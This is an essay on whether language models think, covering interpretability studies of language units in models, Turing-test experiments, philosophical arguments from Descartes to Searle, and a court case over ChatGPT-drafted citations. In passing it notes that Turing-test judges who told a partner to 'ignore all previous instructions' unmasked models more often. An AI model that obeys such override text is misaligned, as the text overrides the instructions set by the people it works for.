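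Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) adapted the method neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language network. They gave models sentences and lists of invented words, then picked out the units (a model's small computing elements) whose activity differed most between the two. When they set the activity of these units to zero, the models did worse at language tasks. These units also predicted activity recorded from human brains better than randomly chosen ones did. The team used the same approach to look for units that specialise in reasoning, with mixed results.

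In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that such units form a language network. A unit's activity is rarely zero, so forcing it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use and may disrupt much besides language. Models also contain a few units up to 20 times as active as their neighbours. A search for large differences is likely to select these, and even rounding their values can ruin a model's performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have found units that the whole model depends on.

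Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of connections that is enough for the model to do a particular task. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The researchers also run the model on "The key on the cabinet", where it should continue with "is". They then give it the original sentence again, but replace the signals outside the proposed circuit with those from the altered sentence. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit must be doing most of the work. They measure this as

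$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing}$$

where $m$ is the whole model's preference for the right answer, $m_C$ is its preference when only the circuit gets the original signals, and $m_\varnothing$ is its preference when every part gets the altered ones. If $F$ is 1, the circuit accounts for the model's full performance. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 0.85.

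They did this for five models, with five formal tasks and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box holds an apple. If models had a language network like the brain's, circuits for different formal tasks should share many connections with one another and few with circuits for functional tasks. The circuits did not fit this pattern, with a typical overlap of 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

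Hanna and colleagues found more separation when they tested whether a circuit for one task could do another. A formal circuit typically achieved 11 per cent of the model's full performance on a different formal task. When they paired a formal task with a functional one, the figure was only 1 or 5 per cent, depending on which task supplied the circuit. They think this test is informative because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most, while overlap counts them all equally. But 11 per cent is still low, and far below what we would expect if a single system handled all grammar.

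Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much sharper division. They tested six larger models on 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about people. Each problem came with an altered version that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, meaning one of the model's units, they estimated how much it contributed to getting the right answer:

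$$a_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{altered}}\right)\times\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each version, and the last term measures how much a small change in that activity would affect the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds differently to the two versions and the answer depends on it.

Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. On average, two tasks shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons if they came from the same group and 3.0 per cent if they came from different groups. They then set the top neurons for one task to the activity they would have had on the altered problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on the other tasks.

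| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same group | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When the researchers disrupted neurons for language, the models made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason, while disrupting neurons for physical reasoning led them to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This double dissociation is in some ways cleaner than the human cases because the researchers chose exactly what to damage. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning.

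Several differences may explain why Hanna and colleagues found less separation. They used smaller models, and their circuits had to include nearly everything a task needs, not just the few most important neurons. Their formal tasks also varied widely, whereas three of the eight language tasks in the newer study test whether words such as "these" match their nouns, and such similar tasks could easily share neurons. But *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that models use the same units for several kinds of grammatical agreement, so at least part of a model's grammar seems to be in one place.

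The choice of method also affects the results. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for units specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but the finding that disabling the English units harmed English more was reliable in only five. How a team measured a unit's importance affected which language it could locate and how cleanly. Han and colleagues got similar results with several ways of disrupting neurons and several cut-off points, which makes their finding more secure, though they ranked neurons by the same basic method throughout.

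The study by Han and colleagues also does not show that these models reason without language. All the social and physical problems were in words, so the models had to read them. The two versions of a problem share most of their wording, so any neuron that helps the model read both in the same way gets a low score and drops out of the comparison. This leaves only the neurons that distinguish one answer from another. Arithmetic may therefore depend on different neurons from grammar, even though both depend on the same mechanisms for reading text.

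### Whether the distinction fits the models

Lupyan and colleagues think the models' "performance profile" does not support a division into formal and functional competence. In the course of learning language, models also learned to infer what a speaker means and to handle "John loves Mary" as well as "Mary loves John", abilities that psychologists had often assumed a learner needs beforehand. Separate circuits for grammar and diagnosis would not justify the division either, in their view, because they would show only that the two tasks make different demands, as one would expect of any two tasks.

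The way researchers classify particular tasks gives this objection some support. A model needs to know something about roses to continue "Roses are a type of" with "flower", but Hanna and colleagues count this as a formal task because it concerns the meaning of a word. Casto and colleagues, who include three of the researchers who proposed the original distinction, admit that the boundary is hard to draw where meaning is involved.

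Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, also questions whether competent speakers need to separate grammar from meaning. Five-year-olds use language well but usually cannot say why a sentence is ungrammatical. In preliminary tests, models that had only been pretrained could write implausible sentences, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write meaningless ones. They could do so after a little further training on examples unrelated to judging grammar. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 wrote grammatical nonsense as well as adults did, and the results included "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins."

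This suggests that a model can become fluent before it can deliberately separate grammar from meaning. But pretrained models are bad at following requests of any kind, which may be why they failed. Lupyan also notes that researchers can recover a sense of grammar from these models by measuring how much probability they assign to a sentence. Like a five-year-old, a model can have separate knowledge of grammar without being able to use it on request.

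Mahowald and colleagues said that text contains so much knowledge about the world that a model might acquire much of functional competence from it. They never claimed that a model could not learn to reason from text. The disagreement is therefore more about how to describe models' abilities than about what those abilities are. If the distinction between fluency and reasoning is a prediction that models trained on language will always reason badly, their progress has refuted it. GPT-2 still supports the narrower claim that a system can have good grammar without good reasoning, as do the experiments in which researchers damaged one ability and left the other mostly intact.

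*Language and Thought* (2025), a philosophical paper on what language models can teach us about human minds, defends something close to the sufficiency claim. It argues that language models prove that a system can gain significant cognitive abilities just by learning a language from large amounts of text. This is compatible with the failures of GPT-2, which learned from much less text than its successors. But a model trained on text from the web learns more than a language. That text also includes proofs, recipes, arguments and repair manuals, any of which might teach the model something about reasoning that a grammar book and a dictionary would not.

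## Conversation as evidence of a mind

Fluent conversation is stronger evidence of thought when it is harder for something without a mind to hold a conversation. For most of history nothing without a mind could hold one, and philosophers had to guess whether a machine ever would.

### Descartes's test

In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher Descartes compared the heart to a clock, whose movement follows from the arrangement of its weights and wheels. He thought everything animals do has a similar explanation. He believed that if someone built a machine with the organs and shape of a monkey, nobody could tell it from a real one.

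Descartes thought a machine in human shape could be told apart from a person in two ways. It might do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others, and it would be unable to hold a conversation. He accepted that a machine could utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place. But he could not conceive of one that rearranged its words to give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said", in the translation that *Language and Thought* uses.

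Descartes argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does, while reason is a "universal instrument" that people can use in any situation. He thought nobody could in practice fit enough arrangements into one machine to deal with everything that happens in life or that someone might say. So he was impressed by the unlimited range of human talk, not by the words themselves, since even a parrot can say "hello" on one kind of occasion.

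Descartes thought that no machine could converse, because it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each task. This was a sensible conclusion to draw from clocks and fountains. But Alan Turing pointed out that one digital computer can do the work of any other if it has enough memory and speed and the right program, so it needs no new parts for each task. That does not prove that any program can converse, but it removes Descartes's reason for thinking that no machine could.

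### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game for three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

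The interrogator can ask about anything. Turing's specimen questions include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet and the sum 34957 + 70764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

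Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He did not claim that whatever wins the game thinks, though people often credit him with saying so. But he also compared the game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate's sonnet begins by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do instead. The candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one, and holds to this when the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day. Turing thought that answers this good, kept up for long enough, would persuade most doubters.

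Turing did not claim that a machine must win the imitation game to think. A machine might think very differently from a person and so fail to pass for one, just as a person trying to pass for a calculating machine would be given away at once by being slow. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious and did not claim to have explained it. Some critics said that nobody could know that a machine thinks without being the machine. Turing replied that the same standard would stop them from crediting other people with thought, and that people normally avoid this problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

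Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a forecast and not the pass mark, though some organisers of later contests treated it as the pass mark.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that the game is best understood as an account of how people come to treat something as intelligent. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Someone who wants advice or company may accept a machine's answers without questioning them, while an expert looks for its weak points. The same machine can do well with one and badly with the other, so a result means little unless we know what the interrogator asked.

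### Block's table

The American philosopher Ned Block wanted to show that even perfect answers would not be enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) he described a machine that could pass any typed test of a fixed length, such as an hour. People can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. The machine's builders store every conversation in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible throughout. The machine then works like this:

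1. The judge types a remark, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one of them and types its next remark, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its next remark, D.
4. They go on like this until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible answer to whatever the judge says, but it only looks its answers up. Block thought it was about as intelligent as a toaster. The people who decided which conversations were sensible had done all the thinking in advance.

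Block argues against the view that intelligence is just the ability to give sensible answers to anything. He concludes that how a system produces its answers also matters. His argument allows that a computer might think if it worked out its answers in the right way. Block's machine has a separate arrangement for every occasion. Descartes had dismissed such a device as impossible in practice, but Block needs it to be possible only in principle, because he is attacking a definition.

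The best reply accepts Block's point about the definition but denies that it affects the evidence. Suppose the judge could choose from a million different remarks at each turn, and takes 20 turns. The table would then need

$$\left(10^{6}\right)^{20}=10^{120}$$

different branches, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed an argument of this kind in 2007. Nobody could build the table, so anything that really passes a long test must have a more compact way of producing its answers. *Language and Thought* makes a similar point about chatbots, that there is not enough training text in the world for them to work by copying out whole exchanges.

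So a long and varied conversation rules out Block's table, but it does not show that the speaker thinks, because there may be compact methods of producing it that also fall short of thinking.

### Searle's room

John Searle, another American philosopher, argued that no program would be enough, however it worked. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and some questions. The script contains background knowledge, such as what usually happens in restaurants. He also has rules in English for choosing which characters to pass back, based only on the characters' shapes. He does not know that the third batch contains questions or that he is answering them.

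The rules are so good that Searle's answers in Chinese are as convincing as a native speaker's. He might be asked about a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. If the question is whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle passes back the Chinese for "no", though the story never says so. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer following the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

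Searle attacks what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer understands things because it runs the right program. He accepts that a machine might pass Turing's test. He also accepts that some machines think, because he regards the brain as one, but he attributes the brain's thinking to its biology. His argument is more ambitious than Block's because Block objects to one way of producing answers, while Searle's rules could copy any way of processing symbols.

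Searle's critics have a good answer, usually called the systems reply. The man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored writing. He plays the role of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor or a single brain cell to understand Chinese by itself. Searle responded that he could memorise all the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

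But memorising the rules would give him two separate sets of abilities. He could correctly answer a question in Chinese about whether the man ate the hamburger, yet have no idea what someone was talking about if they asked him in English. When he says in English that he understands nothing, he is reporting on only one of these sets. Searle thought it absurd that there could be a second source of understanding in his head. It does seem strange, but so would anyone who had memorised millions of rules and could carry them out at the speed of conversation. The reply shows that the man's ignorance cannot settle whether the system understands Chinese, but it does not show that the system does.

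Searle's conclusion is also about understanding, which is not quite the same as complex thought. If a system correctly concludes from what it was given that the man did not eat his hamburger, someone could call this reasoning and still agree with Searle that nothing in the room knows what a hamburger is.

### Eliza

By the time Searle and Block wrote, people had already seen that a simple program can seem to understand. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published Eliza in 1966. It searched what a user typed for keywords and filled in a template. If the user typed "I am unhappy", for example, it could reply "How long have you been unhappy?" Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can answer most statements with a question without showing any knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him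 to leave the room while she talked to it.

Eliza would fail Descartes's test, because its replies make sense only if the user helps. But a machine that fails a strict test can still convince people. In a public online test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), judges took Eliza for a person in 22 per cent of games, and GPT-3.5, a language model that could write essays, in 20 per cent. A year later, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54 per cent of five-minute conversations, and correctly identified real people in 67 per cent.

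### The three-party test

In those experiments each judge talked to one partner. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen then ran a version closer to Turing's, in which the judge compares a person and a machine directly. They released the first results in 2025 and gave the full account in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

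The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge held two typed conversations side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which partner was human. A typical conversation had eight messages.

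GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 each played with two prompts, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation. Both prompts contained the rules of the game, some recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human. One also described a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Eliza and an older model, GPT-4o, served as comparisons. Judges who were guessing would pick the machine as the human half the time.

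| Machine | Students chose it as the human | Prolific workers chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a character | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with a character | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without a character | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without a character | 28% | 42% |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without a character | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was given a character to play, more often than they picked the real person. They could usually spot Eliza, so they were not just guessing. When they did pick Eliza, it was often because it did not behave as they expected an AI to; one judge, for example, did not think an AI would be so rude.

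In 61 per cent of games the judge made small talk, for instance about a partner's day or job. In half of them the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges most often explained their choices by a partner's style of writing, such as a typing mistake, or by how smoothly the conversation went. They were more accurate when they typed something bizarre or told a partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. They were also more accurate when they chose a partner as the human because that partner didn't know something any AI would know.

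These were mostly friendly conversations, in Dennett's sense, and the results are weak evidence about reasoning. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent when it was given a character description. The description changed how the model wrote, but it is hard to see how it could have improved the model's thinking. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and the models did well partly because they made humanlike mistakes.

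Jones and Bergen still think the models passed. They argue that every program needs instructions, and that without any, a chatbot would say it is an AI. They add that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, because each time a model won, it seemed more human than a real person who was also trying to seem human. However, nobody had told the real people to play a character, and they might have done better with the same advice.

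### Longer games

Turing's game can last longer than five minutes. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, and judges took about 12 minutes in a typical game against the model, GPT-4-Turbo. Other games had men imitate women, as Turing had described. Judges mistook the man for the woman in 21 of 37 games, but they mistook the model for the person in only 1 of 37. By Turing's own comparison, the model failed badly. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits explain why machines passed in other studies.

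Time is probably not the main reason. In Temtsin and colleagues' data, judges who took longer were not reliably more or less accurate. Jones and Bergen repeated their own test with 15-minute conversations, and judges still chose GPT-5 in 59 per cent of cases, Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent and Eliza in 17 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its prompt asked for formal language with frequent grammatical errors, which may not have been very convincing.

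A newer model has also passed without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and expected it to fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from. They gave the model the same description of the experiment as the human players and had it write its own prompt, rather than writing a character for it. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

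The judges did worst when they relied on language. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign that they were talking to a person, but such judgements were wrong significantly more often than right. They did somewhat better when they asked about memories and feelings, or tried to exploit what they knew about the limits of language models. Segersven and Henttonen argue that the test measures whether a speaker can pass as a member of a particular community. They mention an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

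Judges can no longer rely on ordinary conversation to tell a person from a machine. Some researchers cite this in support of the claim, made in 2026, that language models already have human-level intelligence. But judges may fail to tell the two apart simply because they ask questions that a thinker and an imitator would answer alike.

### How much a conversation is worth

*RogueAI* (2026), a paper about a detective game played with chatbots, describes the change in terms of scarcity. Fluent, fitting text was a useful sign of thought when almost nothing else could produce it. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes.

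Suppose an observer meets something unfamiliar and gives it a 10 per cent chance of being able to think, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then turns out to be fluent. If 90 per cent of thinking things are fluent, but only one unthinking thing in a thousand is, the observer should multiply the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. The odds become 100 to 1, so the probability that it can think is now about 99 per cent.

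Now suppose developers have trained many programs to imitate human writing, so 60 per cent of the unthinking things the observer might meet are fluent. The multiplier falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and the probability of thought rises only from 10 to 14 per cent.

The observer can do better by setting a new and hard problem. Suppose that thinking things solve it half the time and unthinking things one time in a hundred. If the answer is correct, the odds become

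$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.9}{0.6}\times\frac{0.5}{0.01}=\frac{1}{9}\times 1.5\times 50\approx 8.3$$

and the probability of thought is about 89 per cent. A wrong answer would matter much less, because thinking things often fail at hard problems too. It would lower the probability from 14 to about 8 per cent.

Multiplying the two pieces of evidence assumes that they are independent once we know whether the thing thinks:

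$$P(\text{fluent and correct}\mid\text{thinks})=P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{thinks})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{thinks})$$

Among things that do not think, too, fluent ones must be no more likely to solve the problem than silent ones. This is doubtful for chatbots, because the text that made them fluent also contains many solved problems. If a fluent imitator has a 10 per cent chance of giving the right answer without thinking, the multiplier for a correct answer is 5 instead of 50, and the final probability is only 45 per cent. The problem therefore has to be new, not a familiar one with the names changed. For the same reason, ten similar problems provide much less than ten times the evidence of one.

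The numbers also depend on what "thinks" means. Someone who agrees with Searle may say that a program could solve any problem without understanding it. For that person, a correct answer is about as likely with understanding as without it, so no answer can reveal understanding. A correct answer could still be good evidence of reasoning.

### People who do not speak

Silence can mislead an observer too. With the numbers from before chatbots, 10 per cent of thinking things are not fluent, compared with 99.9 per cent of unthinking ones, so silence divides the odds of thought by about ten. That may be reasonable for an unfamiliar object. But silence is no longer evidence about thought once the observer knows why someone does not speak, so it is a mistake to reason this way about a deaf child. A child who has never heard speech would be silent whether or not they could think.

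People have often mistaken an inability to speak for a lack of intelligence. Aristotle wrote that those born blind are more intelligent than those born deaf and mute, since people learn so much by hearing. Descartes, by contrast, pointed out that people born deaf and mute usually invent signs of their own, and he counted this as proof that they have reason. In the 1910s the psychologists Rudolf Pintner and Donald Paterson found that the intelligence tests of the time were unsuitable for deaf children because they relied on language, so they assembled a set that used puzzles and blocks instead.

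*AI and its consequences for the written word* quotes the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's line that "what is dimly said is dimly thought". It suggests that people impressed by chatbots reverse this and assume that whatever is clearly said is clearly thought. The essay *Language Is a Poor Heuristic for Intelligence* treats both inferences as forms of the same mistake, and focuses mainly on autistic people who do not speak. It draws on memoirs by people who had no way to communicate for ten years or more. They understood what others said about them, including that they were stupid, and some had to repeat alphabet drills when they could already read well.

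The essay suggests that many nonspeaking children, and perhaps most, have ordinary intelligence. Memoirs can't show this, because only people who found a way to communicate could write them. Some memoirists type on their own, which is strong evidence of thought. Others point to letters on a board with a helper's support, which is more doubtful evidence. In a related method, a helper steadies the person's hand while they type. Researchers tested this method in the 1990s by showing the helper and the nonspeaking person different pictures, and the typed answers usually named what the helper had seen. Those answers are therefore not evidence either way about whether the nonspeaking people could think.

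Tests that need no words are more informative. In 2015 Valérie Courchesne and colleagues studied 30 autistic children who spoke little or not at all. None could complete a standard intelligence test, but 26 could complete a test in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern and put it in place by hand. Seventeen of those 26 scored between the 5th and 90th percentiles for their age.

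## The argument that a model of language cannot think

The nonspeaking children who solved pattern puzzles are further evidence that people can think without language. In November 2025, Benjamin Riley used evidence of this kind to argue that chatbots have language but do not think. Riley, the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, was answering company leaders who had said they would soon build machines at least as intelligent as people. His essay, "Large Language Mistake", appeared in The Verge, a technology news site, and its argument has four steps:

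1. Human thinking is largely independent of language. Different brain areas are active when people reason and when they use language, and people who lose their language can still think.
2. Chatbots are models of language. They find correlations between words in an enormous amount of text and use them to predict what comes next.
3. Chatbots therefore reproduce the communicative function of language, and not the separate process of thinking.
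4. More text and more computing power will therefore not give them intelligence that matches people's.

Riley argues that people who lose the ability to speak can still reason, form beliefs and fall in love, but a language model without language would be nothing at all. He also doubts that a model could produce a new scientific theory, because he thinks such theories come from people who are dissatisfied with the old ones, and a model has no reason to be dissatisfied with its training text. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* quotes Riley's conclusion that a language model will always be "a dead-metaphor machine", which can remix what people have written but never get beyond it.

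### The argument in court

Within days, F. Kay Behm, a federal judge in Michigan, quoted the essay in a December 2025 order in Jarrus v. Governor. *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the order. Michael Jarrus and his mother, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to write a document for the case. It cited real court cases but misrepresented what the courts had decided. A magistrate judge had already warned the pair about using AI. They objected to the warning in the same document, which still contained the phrase "Here's the revised Paragraph 2".

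Behm fined them 300 dollars each for three false citations. The court had waived its fees because they had little money, but Jarrus was spending about 20 dollars a month on ChatGPT. Behm wrote that "an LLM does not reason in the way a litigant must", and quoted Riley's line that such models "emulate the communicative function of language". The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* (2025) shows that the order cites Riley by name.

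Behm had described chatbots in a similar way that July, in an order in *Seither & Cherry Quad Cities, Inc. v. Oakland Automation, LLC* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The order calls them "word guessers", which predict what the next words would be if a sentence appeared on the internet. When they are right, it is because people often write true things. A model will usually describe the Earth as round, but in the right context it will describe the Earth as flat, because the internet contains that too.

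Neither ruling depended on a theory of how chatbots work. A federal rule requires anyone who files a legal document to check the cases it cites, and the July order notes that good faith is no excuse. The fines were reasonable, but they are not evidence that Riley is right, because Jarrus and his mother would have broken the same rule by copying a bad summary from a law professor, who can reason.

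### Two meanings of "language"

Riley's argument is persuasive partly because the word "language" changes its meaning halfway through. He says that thinking is independent of language, by which he means the ability to understand and produce sentences, which depends on particular areas of the brain. But when he says that chatbots are models of language, "language" refers to a huge body of text that people used all their mental abilities to write.

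Suppose a doctor writes, "The rash appeared an hour after the first dose and faded when we stopped the drug, so I suspect an allergy." The doctor may have reached this diagnosis with little help from the brain's language network, but the sentence records it and some of the reasons for it. A language model that learns to predict the last word of many such notes could learn something about drugs and rashes as well as English.

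*The Larger Language Mistake*, a critic's reply to Riley, finds support for this in the research Riley relies on. Fedorenko and colleagues write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thinking, and a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects. This is a good point, but a reflection can also leave a lot out. A photograph of a clock shows the time but not the mechanism. Text might likewise preserve people's conclusions but too little of their reasoning for a network to learn how to reach new ones. Researchers can find out only by training networks and testing them.

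The critic informally tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a joke paper by the software engineer Doug Zongker, in which "chicken" replaces every meaningful word but the numbers and diagrams remain. Claude worked out that the original subject was almost certainly image or video compression, partly from the ratios and picture sizes. This looks like reasoning from very few clues, but it was a single conversation, and the joke is famous enough that Claude's training data may have included discussions of it.

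Riley's conclusion does not follow from his premises without the further claim that a system trained on language can acquire only the abilities of the brain's language network. Brain scans cannot establish this claim, because they show how adult human brains divide up their work, and another system may learn the same things in a different way. People, for example, mostly find their way by sight, which uses largely different areas of the brain from hearing. This does not show that other animals cannot find their way by sound, as bats do in caves.

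Riley answers that intelligence is a vague concept, so the human brain is the best standard we have, and that artificial neural networks began as attempts to imitate the brain. These are good reasons to use brain research when deciding what to test in a chatbot, but not grounds for predicting the results, since a system can share a few design ideas with the brain and still learn from very different material.

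Experiments on models also cast doubt on his contrast between a person without language and a model without it. When Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons that six models used for grammar, the models could mostly still reason, although they had to read the problems in words. "Taking away language" could mean damaging those neurons, which leaves much of the model's ability, or never training the model on text, which leaves nothing. But the second case shows only where the model got its abilities, and a person who had never seen, heard or felt anything would also have little to think about.

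### Training for right answers

Riley and Behm both describe pretraining, in which a model can predict text better by repeating a popular mistake than by stating the truth. But a reasoning model is also trained with reinforcement learning, which doesn't reward popular mistakes, so calling it a "word guesser" leaves out part of its training.

This training has limits that matter in court. A program can check a sum or run code, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether a lawyer has fairly summarised a judgment. A model could therefore become very good at mathematics and remain unreliable about case law. Its performance in one would then be poor evidence of its ability in the other.

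Another of Riley's arguments, which does not depend on brain scans, starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know how to do many things they cannot easily explain, such as riding a bicycle. Riley infers that written text is a large but limited store of knowledge, so training on more of it will not be enough. *The Larger Language Mistake* replies that a sufficiently detailed description of cycling lets a reader infer what riding involves. That is true, but nobody learns to balance by reading. A better reply is that balancing is not complex thought. An engineer who has never ridden a bicycle can still work out why it stays upright, so a chatbot could lack the skill and still be able to do the reasoning.

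The argument about dissatisfaction sets too high a standard for thinking, because very few people ever overturn a scientific theory and the rest still think. The critic adds that even Albert Einstein drew heavily on earlier work by Ernst Mach, James Clerk Maxwell and Hendrik Lorentz, so the line between remixing and originality is unclear. We can find out whether a model can do original work only by examining what it produces.

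Riley is right that fluency alone proves little. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild, who disagrees with him about language models, imagines a program that always writes a grammatical sentence on roughly the right topic. Someone asks it why different American states have different birds as mascots, and it answers, "Birds build nests in many states." Such a program would have an impressive command of English but could answer almost no questions.

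### Rothschild's case for language

In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild draws nearly the opposite lesson from chatbots. Riley thinks they are limited because they learned from language. Rothschild thinks language is the reason they can reason so widely. His argument has three steps:

1. Only AI systems with extensive training on natural language are good at domain-general reasoning, which means drawing sensible conclusions across many subjects and combining information from several of them.
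2. They are good at it because language is abstract and compressed, so a computer needs much less data and processing to make inferences in language than in something like video.
3. Language may therefore make some kinds of thinking easier for people too, and may have evolved partly for that purpose.

In Rothschild's undemanding sense of "reasoning", a system reasons if it regularly produces good inferences that it has not simply memorised, whatever else its mind may lack. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened toilet roll on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the short leg, perhaps slowly because of friction, and might fall off the edge. This answer is sensible, but it assumes that the roll is lying on its side; a roll standing on end would probably stay where it was.

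Rothschild shows how compressed language is by comparing it with video. All of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of video at the quality of a very poor video call takes up about 2.5. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits, and a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million, or 62,500 times as much. The video also shows the thief's coat and the colour of the door, but the owner may only need to know that the bicycle was stolen to decide what to do next.

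Compression matters because inference often involves predicting what comes next, and prediction is harder when more things could plausibly happen. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible continuation. If a model had to choose between 50,000 equally likely words, $H$ would be about 15.6 bits. For a tiny picture made of 100 by 100 dots, each equally likely to be black or white, it would be 10,000 bits.

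These figures exaggerate the difference, because the possibilities are never equally likely. A frame of video usually looks much like the one before it, so most of it is easy to predict. Rothschild accepts that probabilities matter more than the number of options, and adds that text is very predictable too. His point about relevance is more useful. Most of the uncertainty in a video concerns details such as moving leaves and shadows, and a network trained to predict them may learn little about why people steal bicycles.

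However, the explanation has a gap. "Your bicycle has been stolen" is a short message partly because its reader already knows what bicycles and thieves are. An untrained network has no such information, so it can learn very little from one short sentence. It has to learn how these words are connected from a vast number of other sentences. Rothschild allows for this when he says that models benefit from a large amount of information in linguistic form, not from language alone.

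The last step of Rothschild's argument, about human minds, is more tentative. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people need to compress their thoughts only when they speak, because speech is slow, whereas one part of the brain can send huge amounts of information to another. Rothschild replies that a compressed thought might also be easier to draw conclusions from. He presents language models as proof only that this is possible, not that it happens in people. The models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while children also learn by looking at things and handling them.

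He also thinks the models undermine Fodor's argument for an inner code, since they apparently learn to reason in English without first having such a code. A defender of Fodor could answer that a network might develop one during training, but then the code would not have come before the language.

### Video and world models

Rothschild says a system with no language training would prove him wrong if, for example, it continued videos in ways that showed good reasoning about causes, numbers and people's aims, or learned new video games as quickly as people do. He wrote most of the paper in 2024, when no such system existed, and video models have improved a great deal since.

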